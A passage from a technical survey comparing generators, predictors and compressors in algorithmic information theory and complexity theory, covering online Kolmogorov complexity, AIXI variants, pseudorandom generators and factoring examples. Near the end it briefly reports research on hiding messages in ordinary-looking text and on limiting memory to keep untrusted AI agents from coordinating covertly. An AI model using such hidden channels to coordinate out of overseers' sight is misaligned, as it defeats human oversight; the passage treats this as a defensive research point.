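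Alice has used only 3/4 of the probability that a joint distribution can assign, so she could multiply all her numbers by 4/3. Repeating the game for every pair of bits gives her an advantage of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per pair, or about 0.21 bits per symbol. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (Bauwens and Marchenko, 2025) gives the excess as n log(4/3), omitting the division by two in the original theorem.

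Swapping the bits helps because a fixed program can compute the first bit from the second, but not the second from the first. In the game, the second bit is 1 only if Bob crossed one of the two thresholds. When it is 1, the program can rerun Bob's approximations until he crosses a threshold, and which threshold he crosses determines the first bit. If the second bit is 0, the pair must be 00.

Bauwens connects this with the problem of inferring causes from data. Given two series of measurements that may influence each other, one could take the order that makes the dialogue simpler as the direction of influence. Shannon's entropy cannot distinguish the two orders without a time delay, because its chain rule is exact. In Bauwens's example, online complexity distinguishes them almost completely, since knowing one series removes nearly all of the other's complexity but hardly any in the reverse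 direction.

### Computable distributions and limited memory

Bob loses because he has to commit before Alice has finished. If she had to show her final numbers at the start, he could work out the conditional probabilities and match her exactly. Bauwens proves the general version, that every computable semimeasure P is the product of a computable semimeasure for the odd positions and another for the even positions. The first contains the chain-rule factors for the odd positions and the second the rest. Each factor is a ratio of two numbers that a program can compute to any precision. For a lower semicomputable P, estimates of these ratios can rise or fall as the approximation to P improves. The same problem makes M's predictions hard to approximate.

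So if a computable distribution P compresses a sequence as well as any program does, up to a constant, the odd and even complexities add up to C(x) with at most a logarithmic error. The linear excess can occur only for sequences whose regularities no computable distribution fully captures.

A paradox due to Andrej Muchnik has the same limitation. Suppose a coin toss decides who starts each game of a chess tournament, and someone records the tosses and winners in turn. If betting on this record could make a gambler rich, one would expect betting on only the tosses or only the winners to do so too. Muchnik constructed a sequence on which a lower semicomputable betting strategy succeeds, although no such strategy succeeds by betting only on the odd positions or only on the even ones. The paradox disappears if the strategies must be computable.

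Limits on memory restore additivity as well. Bauwens and Marchenko consider programs that use at most s cells of memory and write Cˢ(x) for the length of the shortest one that prints the n-bit string x. They prove that if the separate programs for the odd and even positions can use s + 6n cells plus a constant, their lengths add up to at most Cˢ(x) plus a term of order log s + log n. A program with limited memory has only finitely many configurations, so we can determine whether it halts and therefore compute Cˢ(x). To predict the next bit of a string with complexity below k, we list all n-bit strings with complexity below k that match the bits so far, and give 0 and 1 probabilities proportional to the number of strings that continue with each. There are fewer than 2ᵏ candidates, so the probabilities of the successive bits multiply to more than 2^(−k), and the code lengths for the odd and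 even positions add up to less than k bits.

The count takes an enormous amount of time but little memory, because one can check the strings one at a time. The log s term is necessary because, without it, letting s grow without limit would prove additivity for unbounded programs, which Bauwens refuted. Bauwens and Marchenko see no hope of a similar theorem for time limits, because it would contradict the existence of one-way functions.

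### Predicting with the single shortest program

M averages over every program that fits the data. Someone following Occam's razor might instead predict with only the shortest such program. *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) examines this idea using monotone complexity Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. The corresponding prior is m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)), and its prediction for a symbol b after x is m(xb)/m(x).

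m and M give whole strings very similar weights. For almost every sequence drawn from a computable distribution, the weights differ by at most a constant factor that depends on the sequence. On a computable sequence, m gives the correct next symbol a value of exactly 1, with at most as many exceptions as there are bits in the sequence's shortest program. The exceptions are limited because Km is a whole number that never falls as the string grows, and each exception raises it by at least 1.

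But m can also give the wrong symbol a value of 1, because m(x0) + m(x1) can exceed m(x). Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this happens very often. In a version with three-bit programs, 000 prints 0s forever, and 111 passes whatever follows it to an ordinary universal machine. The other six programs each print a different number of 0s, from zero to five, and then a 1. After the prefix 00, the shortest program that continues with 0 has three bits, and so does the shortest that continues with 1, so m gives both symbols a value of 1. M instead counts the programs. Ignoring those that begin with 111, five programs still fit the data and only one continues with a 1, so M gives the 1 a probability of about 1/5.

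With s-bit programs, m makes this mistake 2ˢ − 2 times on a sequence of all 0s. For s = 64, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ mistakes, while the probabilities M assigns to a 1 over all those steps add up to only about 44. The machine is contrived, but it can run any program for the ordinary machine after a prefix of only 64 bits, so requiring a small compiler constant would not exclude it.

Noise causes a more basic failure. The values of m(xb)/m(x) are always 1 or a smaller power of 1/2, so they cannot converge to a probability of 3/8. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives only values such as 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, so they still cannot converge to 3/8. Hutter does not suggest that m fails on sequences that occur in practice, and mild extra assumptions might be enough to make it work. But an argument based on reading the next symbol off the shortest program for the data so far needs the further premise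 that programs of similar length do not predict a different symbol.

### Conditioning on a real number

For a proper, computable distribution over strings, the conditional probabilities given any prefix with positive probability are computable. They may not be computable when the observation is a real number known to unlimited precision. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs a pair of variables that a program can sample together, but no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

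Their construction uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve in every case. A sampler first picks a program number N at random, choosing n with probability (4/5)·5^(−n). It then generates a real number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while running program N one step per digit. While the program is running, the digits are fair coin flips. If it halts, the next digit comes from a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3, and all later digits are fair again. The sampler never has to determine in advance whether the program will halt.

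Working backwards from X to N does require this knowledge. By Bayes' rule, the probability of N given X depends on how likely each program was to produce X. Relative to a uniform choice of X, that likelihood is 1 for a program that never halts and 4/3 or 2/3 for one that halts, depending on the digit from the biased coin. The normalizing constant is the sum of these likelihoods weighted by the programs' probabilities. Up to a known factor, this constant is a number whose nth base-5 digit is 3 if program n runs forever and 2 or 4 if it halts. Anyone who could compute it for most values of X could solve the halting problem.

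In this example, choosing N first and then X is easy at every step, but the other order requires the conditional distribution of N given X, which is uncomputable. The result matters little for models of text, because every finite prefix is a discrete observation, which the wrapper can handle. Ackerman and colleagues also show that conditioning becomes computable if the real-valued measurement has independent noise with a bounded, computable density, as happens with most instruments.

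### Predicting percepts from actions, or both together

In agent theory, the choice between joint and conditional hypotheses changes what an agent infers from its own behaviour. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which chooses actions to maximize expected reward under a universal prior over environments. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines an environment as taking the agent's actions as input and assigning probabilities to the agent's percepts (its observations and rewards), but not to the actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts and then conditions on the actions.

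In joint AIXI, the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one gives the action "left" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. If joint AIXI goes left, the first becomes nine times as probable as the second, before any percept arrives. In AIXI, the action alone does not change their weights. Wyeth and Hutter describe the joint version as a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what taking it would reveal.

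The difference depends on whether the prior penalizes the complexity of the agent and its environment separately or jointly. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that penalizes them separately, weighting each combination of a policy π and an environment ν by 2^(−K(π)) · 2^(−K(ν)). Conditioning this mixture on the actions recovers AIXI's beliefs about environments, up to a constant factor. A universal prior over whole histories instead counts only once anything that the agent and its environment have in common. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment, because a world containing similar agents has a shorter description. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can then treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate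 too.

Joint modelling can also make an easy environment hard to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which each percept repeats the preceding action. AIXI's prior includes this environment with some weight w, so its total log loss on the percepts is at most −log₂ w bits, whatever the actions are. Drawing on a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they find that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the joint prior's predicted probability of the correct percept never converges to 1, and its total loss on the percepts grows without limit. In terms of online complexity, the percepts need only a constant number of bits given the actions, but the joint prior models them together with actions it cannot predict.

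Leike and Hutter used the same theorem to prove that M's predictions are not lower semicomputable. If they were, a hypothesis that used M's predictions at odd positions and copied the previous bit at even positions would also be lower semicomputable. M would give this hypothesis positive weight and so learn to copy, contradicting the theorem.

Rescaling the joint prior's next-symbol probabilities to add up to 1 partly solves the problem. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent then learns every deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether this result extends to environments with randomness. It is also unclear how much the failure matters in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the sequences that mislead it.

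An agent of this kind also does not fit into any of its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a world containing an ideal agent is not lower semicomputable, because the agent's decisions are not. They therefore enlarge the hypothesis class by giving programs access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves problems no program can. One version of the oracle determines whether the mixture's probability for the next bit exceeds a given number, so it supplies the next-symbol probabilities that M's lower semicomputability does not provide.

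## With limited computation, some distributions are easy to generate and hard to predict

The wrapper that turns a generator into a predictor is a short program, but it has to run the generator on exponentially many settings of the generator's random bits. Under a time limit, it works only for generators that use very few random bits. If one-way functions exist, no fast program can predict some of the distributions that a fast program can generate.

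### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose G stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. To sample from the distribution of G's outputs, a program only has to read a random 128-bit seed s and print G(s), so the distribution has a short, fast generator.

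The distribution also has a short predictor, the wrapper with a copy of G inside, but this predictor has to run G on all 2^128 seeds. A computer that tried 10^18 seeds per second would need about ten trillion years for one prediction. The predictor's average total log loss is at most 128 bits. After a little more than 128 bits of output, usually only one seed still fits the prefix, so every later bit is certain.

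A fast predictor has an average loss of about a million bits. If it did much better, it would give typical outputs of G a far higher probability than 2^(−1,000,000). It could not do the same for most truly random strings, because its probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying its next-symbol probabilities along a string would then be a fast way to distinguish outputs of G from random strings, and G would not be a pseudorandom generator.

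Finzi and colleagues express this gap with a quantity called time-bounded entropy. They consider all programs that can both sample from a distribution and evaluate the probability of a string within a time limit, as any fast predictor can. Among these, they choose one by the minimum description length principle. The expected number of bits it needs for the data is the time-bounded entropy, and its own length is the epiplexity. For a pseudorandom generator from k bits to n bits and programs that run in polynomial time, they prove that

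H_poly(G(U_k)) − H_poly(U_k) > n − k − nε − c.

Here H_poly is the time-bounded entropy, U_k is a random k-bit seed, ε is the tiny advantage a fast test may have in recognizing G's output, and c is a constant. In the example, n − k is 999,872, and an advantage of one in a million would lower the bound by one bit. The theorem concerns what happens as seeds grow longer, so the figures for a 128-bit seed are only an illustration. By contrast, applying a deterministic function such as G can never raise Shannon entropy.

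The choice of format affects which hypothesis ranks highest. In generator form, "G with a random seed" is only as long as G, perhaps a few thousand bits. In predictor form, no fast program of practical length closely approximates this distribution, and a table of all the outputs would need 2^128 entries. The fast predictor with the shortest total description length comes close to assigning every bit a probability of 1/2, since Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of G's output is at most nε plus a constant. So the generator prior favours a particular pseudorandom generator, the predictor prior favours coin flips, and no fast test of the output can show which is right.

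This holds only while the seed is unknown. For any particular seed s, the program "print G(s)" is about 128 bits longer than G, and it predicts every bit correctly and quickly. A single million-bit output has a short, fast description in both formats, although finding it may be infeasible. The two formats differ again if the data contain many outputs with fresh seeds, because a predictor that stores the seeds needs another 128 bits for each output. A mixture of all 2^128 single-seed predictors would do well on every output, but computing its predictions would mean running all of them.

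### Computable and samplable distributions

Complexity theorists have studied similar distinctions since the 1980s. Leonid Levin's 1986 theory of average-case complexity uses distributions whose cumulative distribution function can be computed in polynomial time. This function gives the total probability of a string and all the strings before it in dictionary order. A distribution is samplable, by contrast, if it has a fast generator.

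In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove that a distribution is computable in Levin's sense if and only if it has a fast predictor. With a predictor, F(y) can be computed as a sum. Each position contributes the probability of matching y at all earlier positions times the probability, given that match, of a smaller symbol at that position. The probability of y itself is then added. For the XOR distribution and y = 101, the first position contributes 1/2, the other positions contribute 0, and y itself contributes 1/4, so F(101) = 3/4.

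F also gives the next-bit probabilities. All strings with the same prefix are adjacent in dictionary order, so the probability of a prefix is the difference between two values of F. In the example, the prefix 11 has probability 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and the prefix 1 has probability 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so after a 1, the next bit is 1 with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. These two subtractions replace the exponentially long sum that an evaluator would need. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit Lance Fortnow with showing in 2026 that models with fast next-symbol probabilities produce exactly Levin's class of distributions.

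Every computable distribution is samplable, because a program that predicts each symbol can generate by sampling from its predictions. On the converse, Russell Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that a fast program could sample any samplable distribution symbol by symbol if every fast function were easy to invert on average. Arnon and colleagues consider that hypothesis unreasonable because it would rule out cryptography, but add that "we may be in for surprises".

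Learning to generate can also be easier than learning to predict. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) constructs a class of sets for which an efficient learner, given random members of a set, can find a generator that samples nearly uniformly from it. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can classify points as members or non-members with few mistakes when an adversary chooses the points. This result is only an analogy to next-symbol prediction, because the learner predicts labels for whole points.

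### Formulas followed by their solutions

A distribution can also have a fast evaluator but no fast predictor. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers strings made of a logical formula followed by an assignment of true (1) or false (0) to its variables that makes the formula true. Each such string has weight (1/3)^(length + 1), and all other strings have weight 0. A program can compute the weight of any string quickly because checking an assignment is easy. Each string's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, which is a fixed number.

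Predicting the first bit after the formula is much harder. Any formula φ can be turned into a new formula by adding a variable z in front of the others. The new formula is true if z and all the other variables are 0, or if z is 1 and φ is true. It always has a solution, so it occurs as a prefix with positive probability. The next symbol can be 1 if and only if φ has a solution. A predictor that distinguishes zero from positive probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

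Lin and colleagues show that storing the difficult part in a model's parameters during training would not remove the limitation, assuming that NP ⊄ P/poly. This means that no stored advice of polynomial size makes NP-complete problems easy. Their models may use different parameters for each sequence length, and the parameters may come from any amount of computation or even from an oracle, as long as their size grows only polynomially with the length. Under this assumption, no fast predictor of the permitted size gives positive probability to exactly the right strings. Such a predictor also can't approximate all the positive next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor, even if it uses random bits and the distribution gives every string some probability.

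Lin and colleagues compare four families of model, each of which gives up something:

| Model family | Parameters of polynomial size | Fast weight for a given string | Fast sampling | Sets of strings that can have positive probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-symbol predictors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, sets with a fast membership test |
| Energy-based models, which give unnormalized weights to whole strings | Yes | Yes | No | All sets with a fast membership test |
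| Predictors with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes | All sets in NP |
| Lookup tables | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

### Prediction and order-preserving compression

Arithmetic coding turns any fast predictor into a fast compressor. Mazor and colleagues prove that, conversely, a good compressor provides a good predictor if its code preserves order, meaning that strings earlier in dictionary order have codewords earlier in dictionary order.

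The first step in getting a predictor from such a code is to feed random bits to the decoder. If x has a codeword of ℓ bits, the random bits begin with that codeword with probability 2^(−ℓ), so the decoder outputs x with at least this probability and the log loss of x is at most ℓ. Some random strings may not begin with any codeword, and the construction assigns each of these to a neighbouring output.

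The next-symbol probabilities must also be fast to compute, which is possible because the code preserves order. The random strings that decode to outputs with a given prefix therefore form a single interval. For random strings of 1,000 bits, binary search finds each end of the interval in about 1,000 steps, while trying every string would take 2^1,000. The share of random strings in the interval is the probability of the prefix. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the probability of the prefix with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the prefix alone.

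An order-preserving code for the XOR distribution assigns the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the outputs 000, 011, 101 and 110. The random strings 10 and 11 produce the outputs that begin with 1, and only 11 produces an output that begins with 11. So if the first bit is 1, the second bit is also 1 with probability 1/2.

The resulting predictor's expected loss is no larger than the expected code length. Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a code that is at most two bits longer than the predictor's loss. Fast prediction and fast order-preserving compression are therefore equivalent to within two bits for a whole sequence of any length.

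Delétang and colleagues had used a different construction, which compares how much each possible next symbol lengthens the compressed prefix. It does not need the code to preserve order, but it can introduce an error at every step, whereas in the construction of Mazor and colleagues the code's error enters only once. Code lengths are whole numbers, so the predicted odds between two symbols are always a power of two. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest available pair is 2/3 and 1/3. The extra loss is at least 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

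If one-way functions exist, compressors that don't preserve order can do far better than any fast predictor. In Mazor and colleagues' example, a source picks n random bits x and outputs the 2n-bit string G(x) followed by x. A compressor can send x alone, and the receiver can recompute G(x). This takes n bits, the entropy of the source, so no code does better on average. But this code doesn't preserve the order of the outputs, so the codewords for outputs with a given prefix are scattered among all 2^n codewords, and binary search can't count them. For every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any fast predictor has an expected loss of at least (2 − ε)n bits.

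The proof uses a better predictor to build a test for outputs of G:

1. Multiply the predictor's probabilities for the first 2n bits, and let the string pass if the product is at least 2^(c−2n), for some constant c.
2. On random strings, the product averages 2^(−2n), so at most a share 2^(−c) of them can pass.
3. If the predictor's excess loss were below (1 − ε)n, its average loss on G(x) would be below (2 − ε)n. For large n, a share of at least about ε/2 of G's outputs would then pass.

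With ε = 0.1 and c = 5, almost 5% of G's outputs would pass, but at most 3.2% of random strings. No fast test can show such a difference if G is a pseudorandom generator.

This distribution separates prediction from generation and evaluation more clearly than the seed example does. Its generator is short and fast, and so is its evaluator, which returns 2^(−n) if applying G to the last n bits gives the first 2n bits, and 0 otherwise. The distribution can therefore rank near the top under a prior over fast programs that evaluate whole strings, but not under a prior over fast predictors.

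Conversely, Mazor and colleagues prove that if infinitely-often one-way functions do not exist, any fast code yields a fast predictor that is almost as good, whether or not the code preserves order. An infinitely-often one-way function must be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily at every sufficiently large one. Decoding random bits still generates suitable samples, so one can predict the next symbol by finding typical random bits that would have produced the prefix. This requires inverting a fast function, and Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 how to use an inverter to find such bits. The predictor has a small additional statistical error, so the equivalence is only approximate.

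### Sampling one symbol at a time

A predictor has to output probabilities, while a program that writes text one symbol at a time only has to draw each symbol with the right frequency. Arnon and colleagues find that even this weaker requirement is too hard for some distributions. Let f be a one-way function, and generate each string by drawing a random n-bit x and writing f(x) followed by x. A step-by-step sampler that continues accurately from the prefix f(x) writes an input that f maps to f(x). Arnon and colleagues show that a fast sampler of this kind whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target was at most log₂ n would invert f with probability at least 1/n.

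Arnon and colleagues use pseudoentropy to characterize the distributions that fast programs can sample step by step. A variable has pseudoentropy of at least h bits if there is some variable with entropy h that no fast test can distinguish from it. Next-block pseudoentropy applies this idea to each symbol given the true prefix and sums over all positions. For the million-bit outputs of G, no fast test can distinguish the next bit from a fair coin flip, so the next-block pseudoentropy is about a million bits, while the true entropy is at most 128. They prove that a distribution has a fast step-by-step sampler with small error if and only if the gap between its next-block pseudoentropy and its true entropy is small.

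One half of the proof idea compares log losses. Suppose the next symbol has an entropy of h bits, but no fast test can distinguish it from a substitute with an entropy of h + δ. An accurate sampler's probabilities have an average log loss close to h on the true symbols, but at least h + δ on the substitutes, because average log loss cannot be lower than the entropy. If a fast program could estimate these probabilities, it could distinguish the true symbols from the substitutes by measuring the loss, which contradicts the assumption. Every fast sampler must therefore have an error of about δ or more.

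Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng proved this in 2012, along with the other half, that a fast sampler exists whenever there is no such substitute. Arnon and colleagues apply Vadhan and Zheng's theorem to a randomly chosen position. The error for the whole sequence is then the sum of the errors at all positions, by the chain rule.

A sampler with private memory can avoid the problem. In the seed example, it draws the 128-bit seed s at the first step, stores it, and then prints G(s) one bit at a time. Arnon and colleagues prove that a program can do without k bits of such memory by reconstructing a plausible state from the prefix, but their method takes about 2^k times as much computation.

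1. Run the first step of the original sampler m times, and keep the states from those runs that printed the first symbol of the prefix.
2. Draw m new states from the ones just kept, after adding one to the count of every possible state so that none has probability zero. Run the next step from each, and keep the states from runs that printed the next symbol of the prefix.
3. Repeat this to the end of the prefix. Then draw one state and run the sampler from it to get the new symbol.

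In the proof, m is about 4n²A·2^k/δ for a sequence of n symbols from an alphabet of size A, where δ is the permitted total error. Each step adds an expected error of at most 2A·2^k/m to the estimated state, and this error carries over to later steps. Adding up the accumulated errors across all steps gives a total below n²A·2^k/m, which is within δ.

Removing 10 bits of memory multiplies the computation by about a thousand, and removing 128 bits multiplies it by about 3.4 × 10^38. Any method that estimates an unknown distribution over the states from samples needs on the order of 2^k samples. Arnon and colleagues do not prove that every memoryless program needs that much computation, but the seed example suggests that it is hard to avoid.

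A language model has no hidden memory if everything it retains between steps can be recomputed from the prompt and the text so far. Arnon and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot accurately sample the output of a pseudorandom generator, even with a private memory that grows logarithmically with the length of the output. They obtain a similar limit for public-key steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text without a secret shared in advance. They suggest that limiting memory could help prevent untrusted AI agents from coordinating covertly.

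### Unproved assumptions and natural data

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions. Mazor and colleagues assume no more than they need, since they also prove that the gap between compression and prediction would nearly close without infinitely-often one-way functions. Lin and colleagues' assumption could be true even if one-way functions did not exist, but it implies only that a fast predictor fails on some formulas, which could be so rare that the average loss hardly changes. The argument from pseudorandom generators applies to typical outputs, so it implies that a fast predictor's average loss is large.

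Even if the assumptions are true, natural data may contain few distributions of this kind. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets with a fast membership test are hard for next-symbol predictors. They connect this question to how hard NP-complete problems are on average, where most questions are also open.

In an experiment on ordinary text, they also multiplied the probabilities from a trained next-symbol model by a learned factor that depends on the whole string. This slightly improved the predictions for both types of network and all three text collections they tried. The small gain is only weak evidence that factorization is not a serious obstacle for such text, because their method of training the extra factor uses data less efficiently than ordinary training does and may have missed a larger benefit.

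Real files contain cryptographic material, such as keys and hashes. A fast learner that cannot find the underlying secret has to treat this material as noise, whether it represents its hypotheses as generators or as predictors. The choice of representation affects what the learner can believe about the source, but does not help it predict the next bit.

Less extreme gaps may be more common. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between quadratic time and slower polynomials, or between fixed and variable circuit depth, could matter for neural networks. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates of a simple rule, starting from random states. The loss fell quickly for rule 15 and more gradually for rule 54, but it did not improve for rule 30. A short program can compute the answer for any of the three rules with about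 3,000 cell updates, so a theory that allows any polynomial running time would not predict the failure on rule 30. That failure reflects limits on what these networks could learn or compute per symbol.

### Writing the hidden variables out first

Changing the sequence can often make prediction easy. If each sample consists of the seed followed by G's output, a predictor can give probability 1/2 to each value of the 128 seed bits, then run G and predict the remaining million bits with certainty. This works for any fast generator that uses a limited number of random bits, if the sequence lists those bits before the output. The predictor is only a fixed number of bits longer than the generator, and at worst it has to run the generator once per symbol. Generators and predictors therefore remain equivalent up to a constant number of bits under a time limit, but for a longer sequence than the original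 one.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for any set in NP, there is a fast predictor over longer strings that gives positive probability to exactly the members of that set once the hidden symbols are deleted. In their construction, all the hidden symbols come before the visible ones. Hidden symbols at the end add no power, because the predictor's probabilities for the visible part do not depend on what comes afterwards.

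The probability of a visible string is a sum over all the hidden strings that could have preceded it, and there may be exponentially many. In the seed example, a model with a hidden seed generates perfect new samples, but given the first half of an existing output, it cannot continue correctly without finding the seed. It also cannot quickly compute its log loss on that output, which makes the model hard to compare with other hypotheses.

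So this reply works well when the data include the hidden variables, for example when a worked solution comes before its answer. It also helps when a model can produce useful intermediate text. Lin and colleagues mention "self-talk", in which a language model writes an analysis of the text so far before predicting the next visible symbol. Writing this text can help with a long calculation, but it does not make a random seed feasible to guess. Whether a prior over predictors resembles one over generators therefore depends partly on which variables the learner observes.

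### Easy next symbols and hard endings

Conversely, every next-symbol probability can be easy to compute while simple questions about the whole sequence are hard to answer. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs an example from a logical formula with m variables. The model first writes m fair random bits, which assign values to the variables. If the assignment makes the formula true, the next symbol is an end marker. Otherwise the model writes one of two filler symbols, each with probability 1/2, and then the end marker.

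A sequence with a satisfying assignment has probability 2^(−m), and every other possible sequence has half that. Finding the most probable sequence would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, so it is NP-hard. The probability that the sequence is exactly m + 1 symbols long is even harder to compute, because it equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. For the formula "A or B, and not C", three of the eight assignments work, so the probability is 3/8. For formulas in general, computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

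Sampling from a model on the condition that its output has a certain length or ending requires numbers of this kind, because each step depends on how likely each possible next symbol is to lead to an output that meets the condition. Pachet and Roy point out that the same difficulty affects filling a gap between two given passages, writing a line with an exact number of syllables, and ending a line with a particular rhyme. In practice, developers use approximate methods or train separate models for such tasks. These can produce good output, but they don't guarantee that outputs have the right probabilities or that every valid answer remains possible.

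A condition on the whole sequence can therefore make a hypothesis easy to state but hard to predict with. Specifying "the output of this model, given that it ends with v" takes only the description of the model, the string v and a few more words. One can generate from this distribution by sampling from the model until an output ends with v, but this takes too long if that ending is rare. One can quickly compute the relative probability of any given string by checking its ending and then running the original predictor along it. But there may be no fast rule for predicting the next symbol under this condition, even though the original model has one.

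Conditioning on a given beginning is easy, because the model continues from there. Conditioning on an ending is also feasible if the next-symbol probabilities depend only on a small, bounded state, as in a Markov model that uses just the last few symbols. An algorithm can then work backwards and compute the probability of reaching the ending from each state. In a general autoregressive model, these probabilities may depend on the entire prefix, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the prefix's length.

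## How the order of prediction changes what is simple

Autoregressive factorization can start at either end of a sequence or follow any other order, and the chain rule gives the same joint probability. With unlimited computation, a wrapper program can therefore use brute force to turn a predictor for one order into a predictor for another. The wrapper adds a fixed number of bits to the predictor's description, plus the bits that specify the new order. Under a time limit, the wrapper is too slow to use, and a distribution can be easy to predict from one end but apparently infeasible from the other.

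### Two primes and their product

Suppose a source picks two random 2,048-bit primes, p < q, and writes down p, then q, then their product. A short, fast program can predict this sequence about as well as possible. While a prime is incomplete, the program tries random endings, keeps those that pass a primality test, and uses them to estimate the probability of each possible next digit. Once both primes are complete, it multiplies them and predicts the product with certainty.

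Now suppose the source writes the product first. A predictor with unlimited time has the same total log loss as before, because a product of two primes has only one factorization and so determines everything that follows. But a fast predictor would have to factor the product, and nobody has published a fast way to factor numbers of this size.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use such numbers to distinguish writing a whole document from predicting it left to right. Each of their documents consists of the words "The prime factors of m are" followed by two random primes, with their product in place of m. A program can write one quickly by choosing the primes before it prints anything. A left-to-right model has to print m first, and if it could then continue correctly, anyone could use it to factor m. Cao and Vempala assume that, for large enough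 numbers, any polynomial-time algorithm finds the factors at most 1% of the time. They conclude that, when the numbers are large enough, the output of any fast left-to-right model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of documents, so it is at most 1.

A prior over short, fast predictors therefore ranks this source high if the primes come first and low if the product comes first. The numbers must be larger as factoring improves. The public record for factoring a number of this kind had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and rose to 896 bits in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported that month in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The product in the example has about 4,096 bits. Factoring is assumed to be hard only for ordinary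 computers, since a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained language models on a small version of the problem, with 100 million examples and primes below 100,000. They trained one model to predict each example forwards, from the primes to the product, and the other to predict it backwards. The table gives the models' average log losses in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

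| Order | Smaller prime p | Larger prime q | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes first, lowest possible | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Primes first, trained model | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Product first, lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Product first, trained model | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | about 30 |

The forward model learned to multiply, but imperfectly. The backward model extracted less than one bit of information about q from the product. Once it also had q, it found p almost perfectly, which only takes a division. It also lost almost 4 nats on the product itself, because it couldn't tell which numbers are products of two primes. The backward loss reflects what a network of this kind learned from the examples, not cryptographic hardness. The primes are so small that a computer can factor any of the products by trying fewer than 10,000 possible divisors.

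### Symmetry of information and time limits

Without a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity is almost independent of order:

K(x) + K(y | x) ≈ K(y) + K(x | y),

where the two sides differ by at most a term that grows logarithmically. This property is called symmetry of information. Both sides are close to K(x, y), the complexity of the pair. They cannot be much smaller, because a description of x followed by a description of y given x describes the pair.

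They cannot be much larger. If the pair has complexity k, it appears in the list of all pairs with complexity at most k. If y appears in that list with about 2^m different partners, someone who has y can identify x by its position among them, using about m bits. The list contains fewer than 2^(k+1) pairs, so at most about 2^(k−m) strings can have that many partners, and about k − m bits are enough to identify y. The two descriptions together take about k bits.

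Making this list requires running every program of up to k bits for as long as it takes, so the argument fails under a time limit. For example, describing the primes p and q takes about 4,096 bits, and describing their product then takes almost no additional bits. Describing the product first also takes about 4,096 bits, but a fast program then needs many more bits to recover p and q, unless factoring is easy.

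Finzi and colleagues note that symmetry of information does not extend to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. In the 1990s, Luc Longpré and others showed that symmetry under a time limit would rule out the one-way functions used in cryptography, and asked whether the converse was true. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and colleagues proved that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry of information fails on average for a time-bounded complexity whose programs may use random bits. "On average" means that some fast program generates pairs of strings for which the equation often fails.

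For time-bounded entropy, Finzi and colleagues prove that order matters if f is a one-way permutation, meaning a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X). Then for every constant c and all large enough n,

H_poly(Y) + H_poly(X | Y) > H_poly(X) + H_poly(Y | X) + c log₂ n.

The proof bounds each of the four terms:

1. X and Y are both uniformly distributed, so each costs n bits on its own, up to a constant.
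2. Given X, a program can compute Y = f(X), so Y costs at most a constant number of bits.
3. Given Y, a fast predictor assigns some probability to the correct X. Sampling from the predictor would invert f with that probability, so its average must be below n^(−c).
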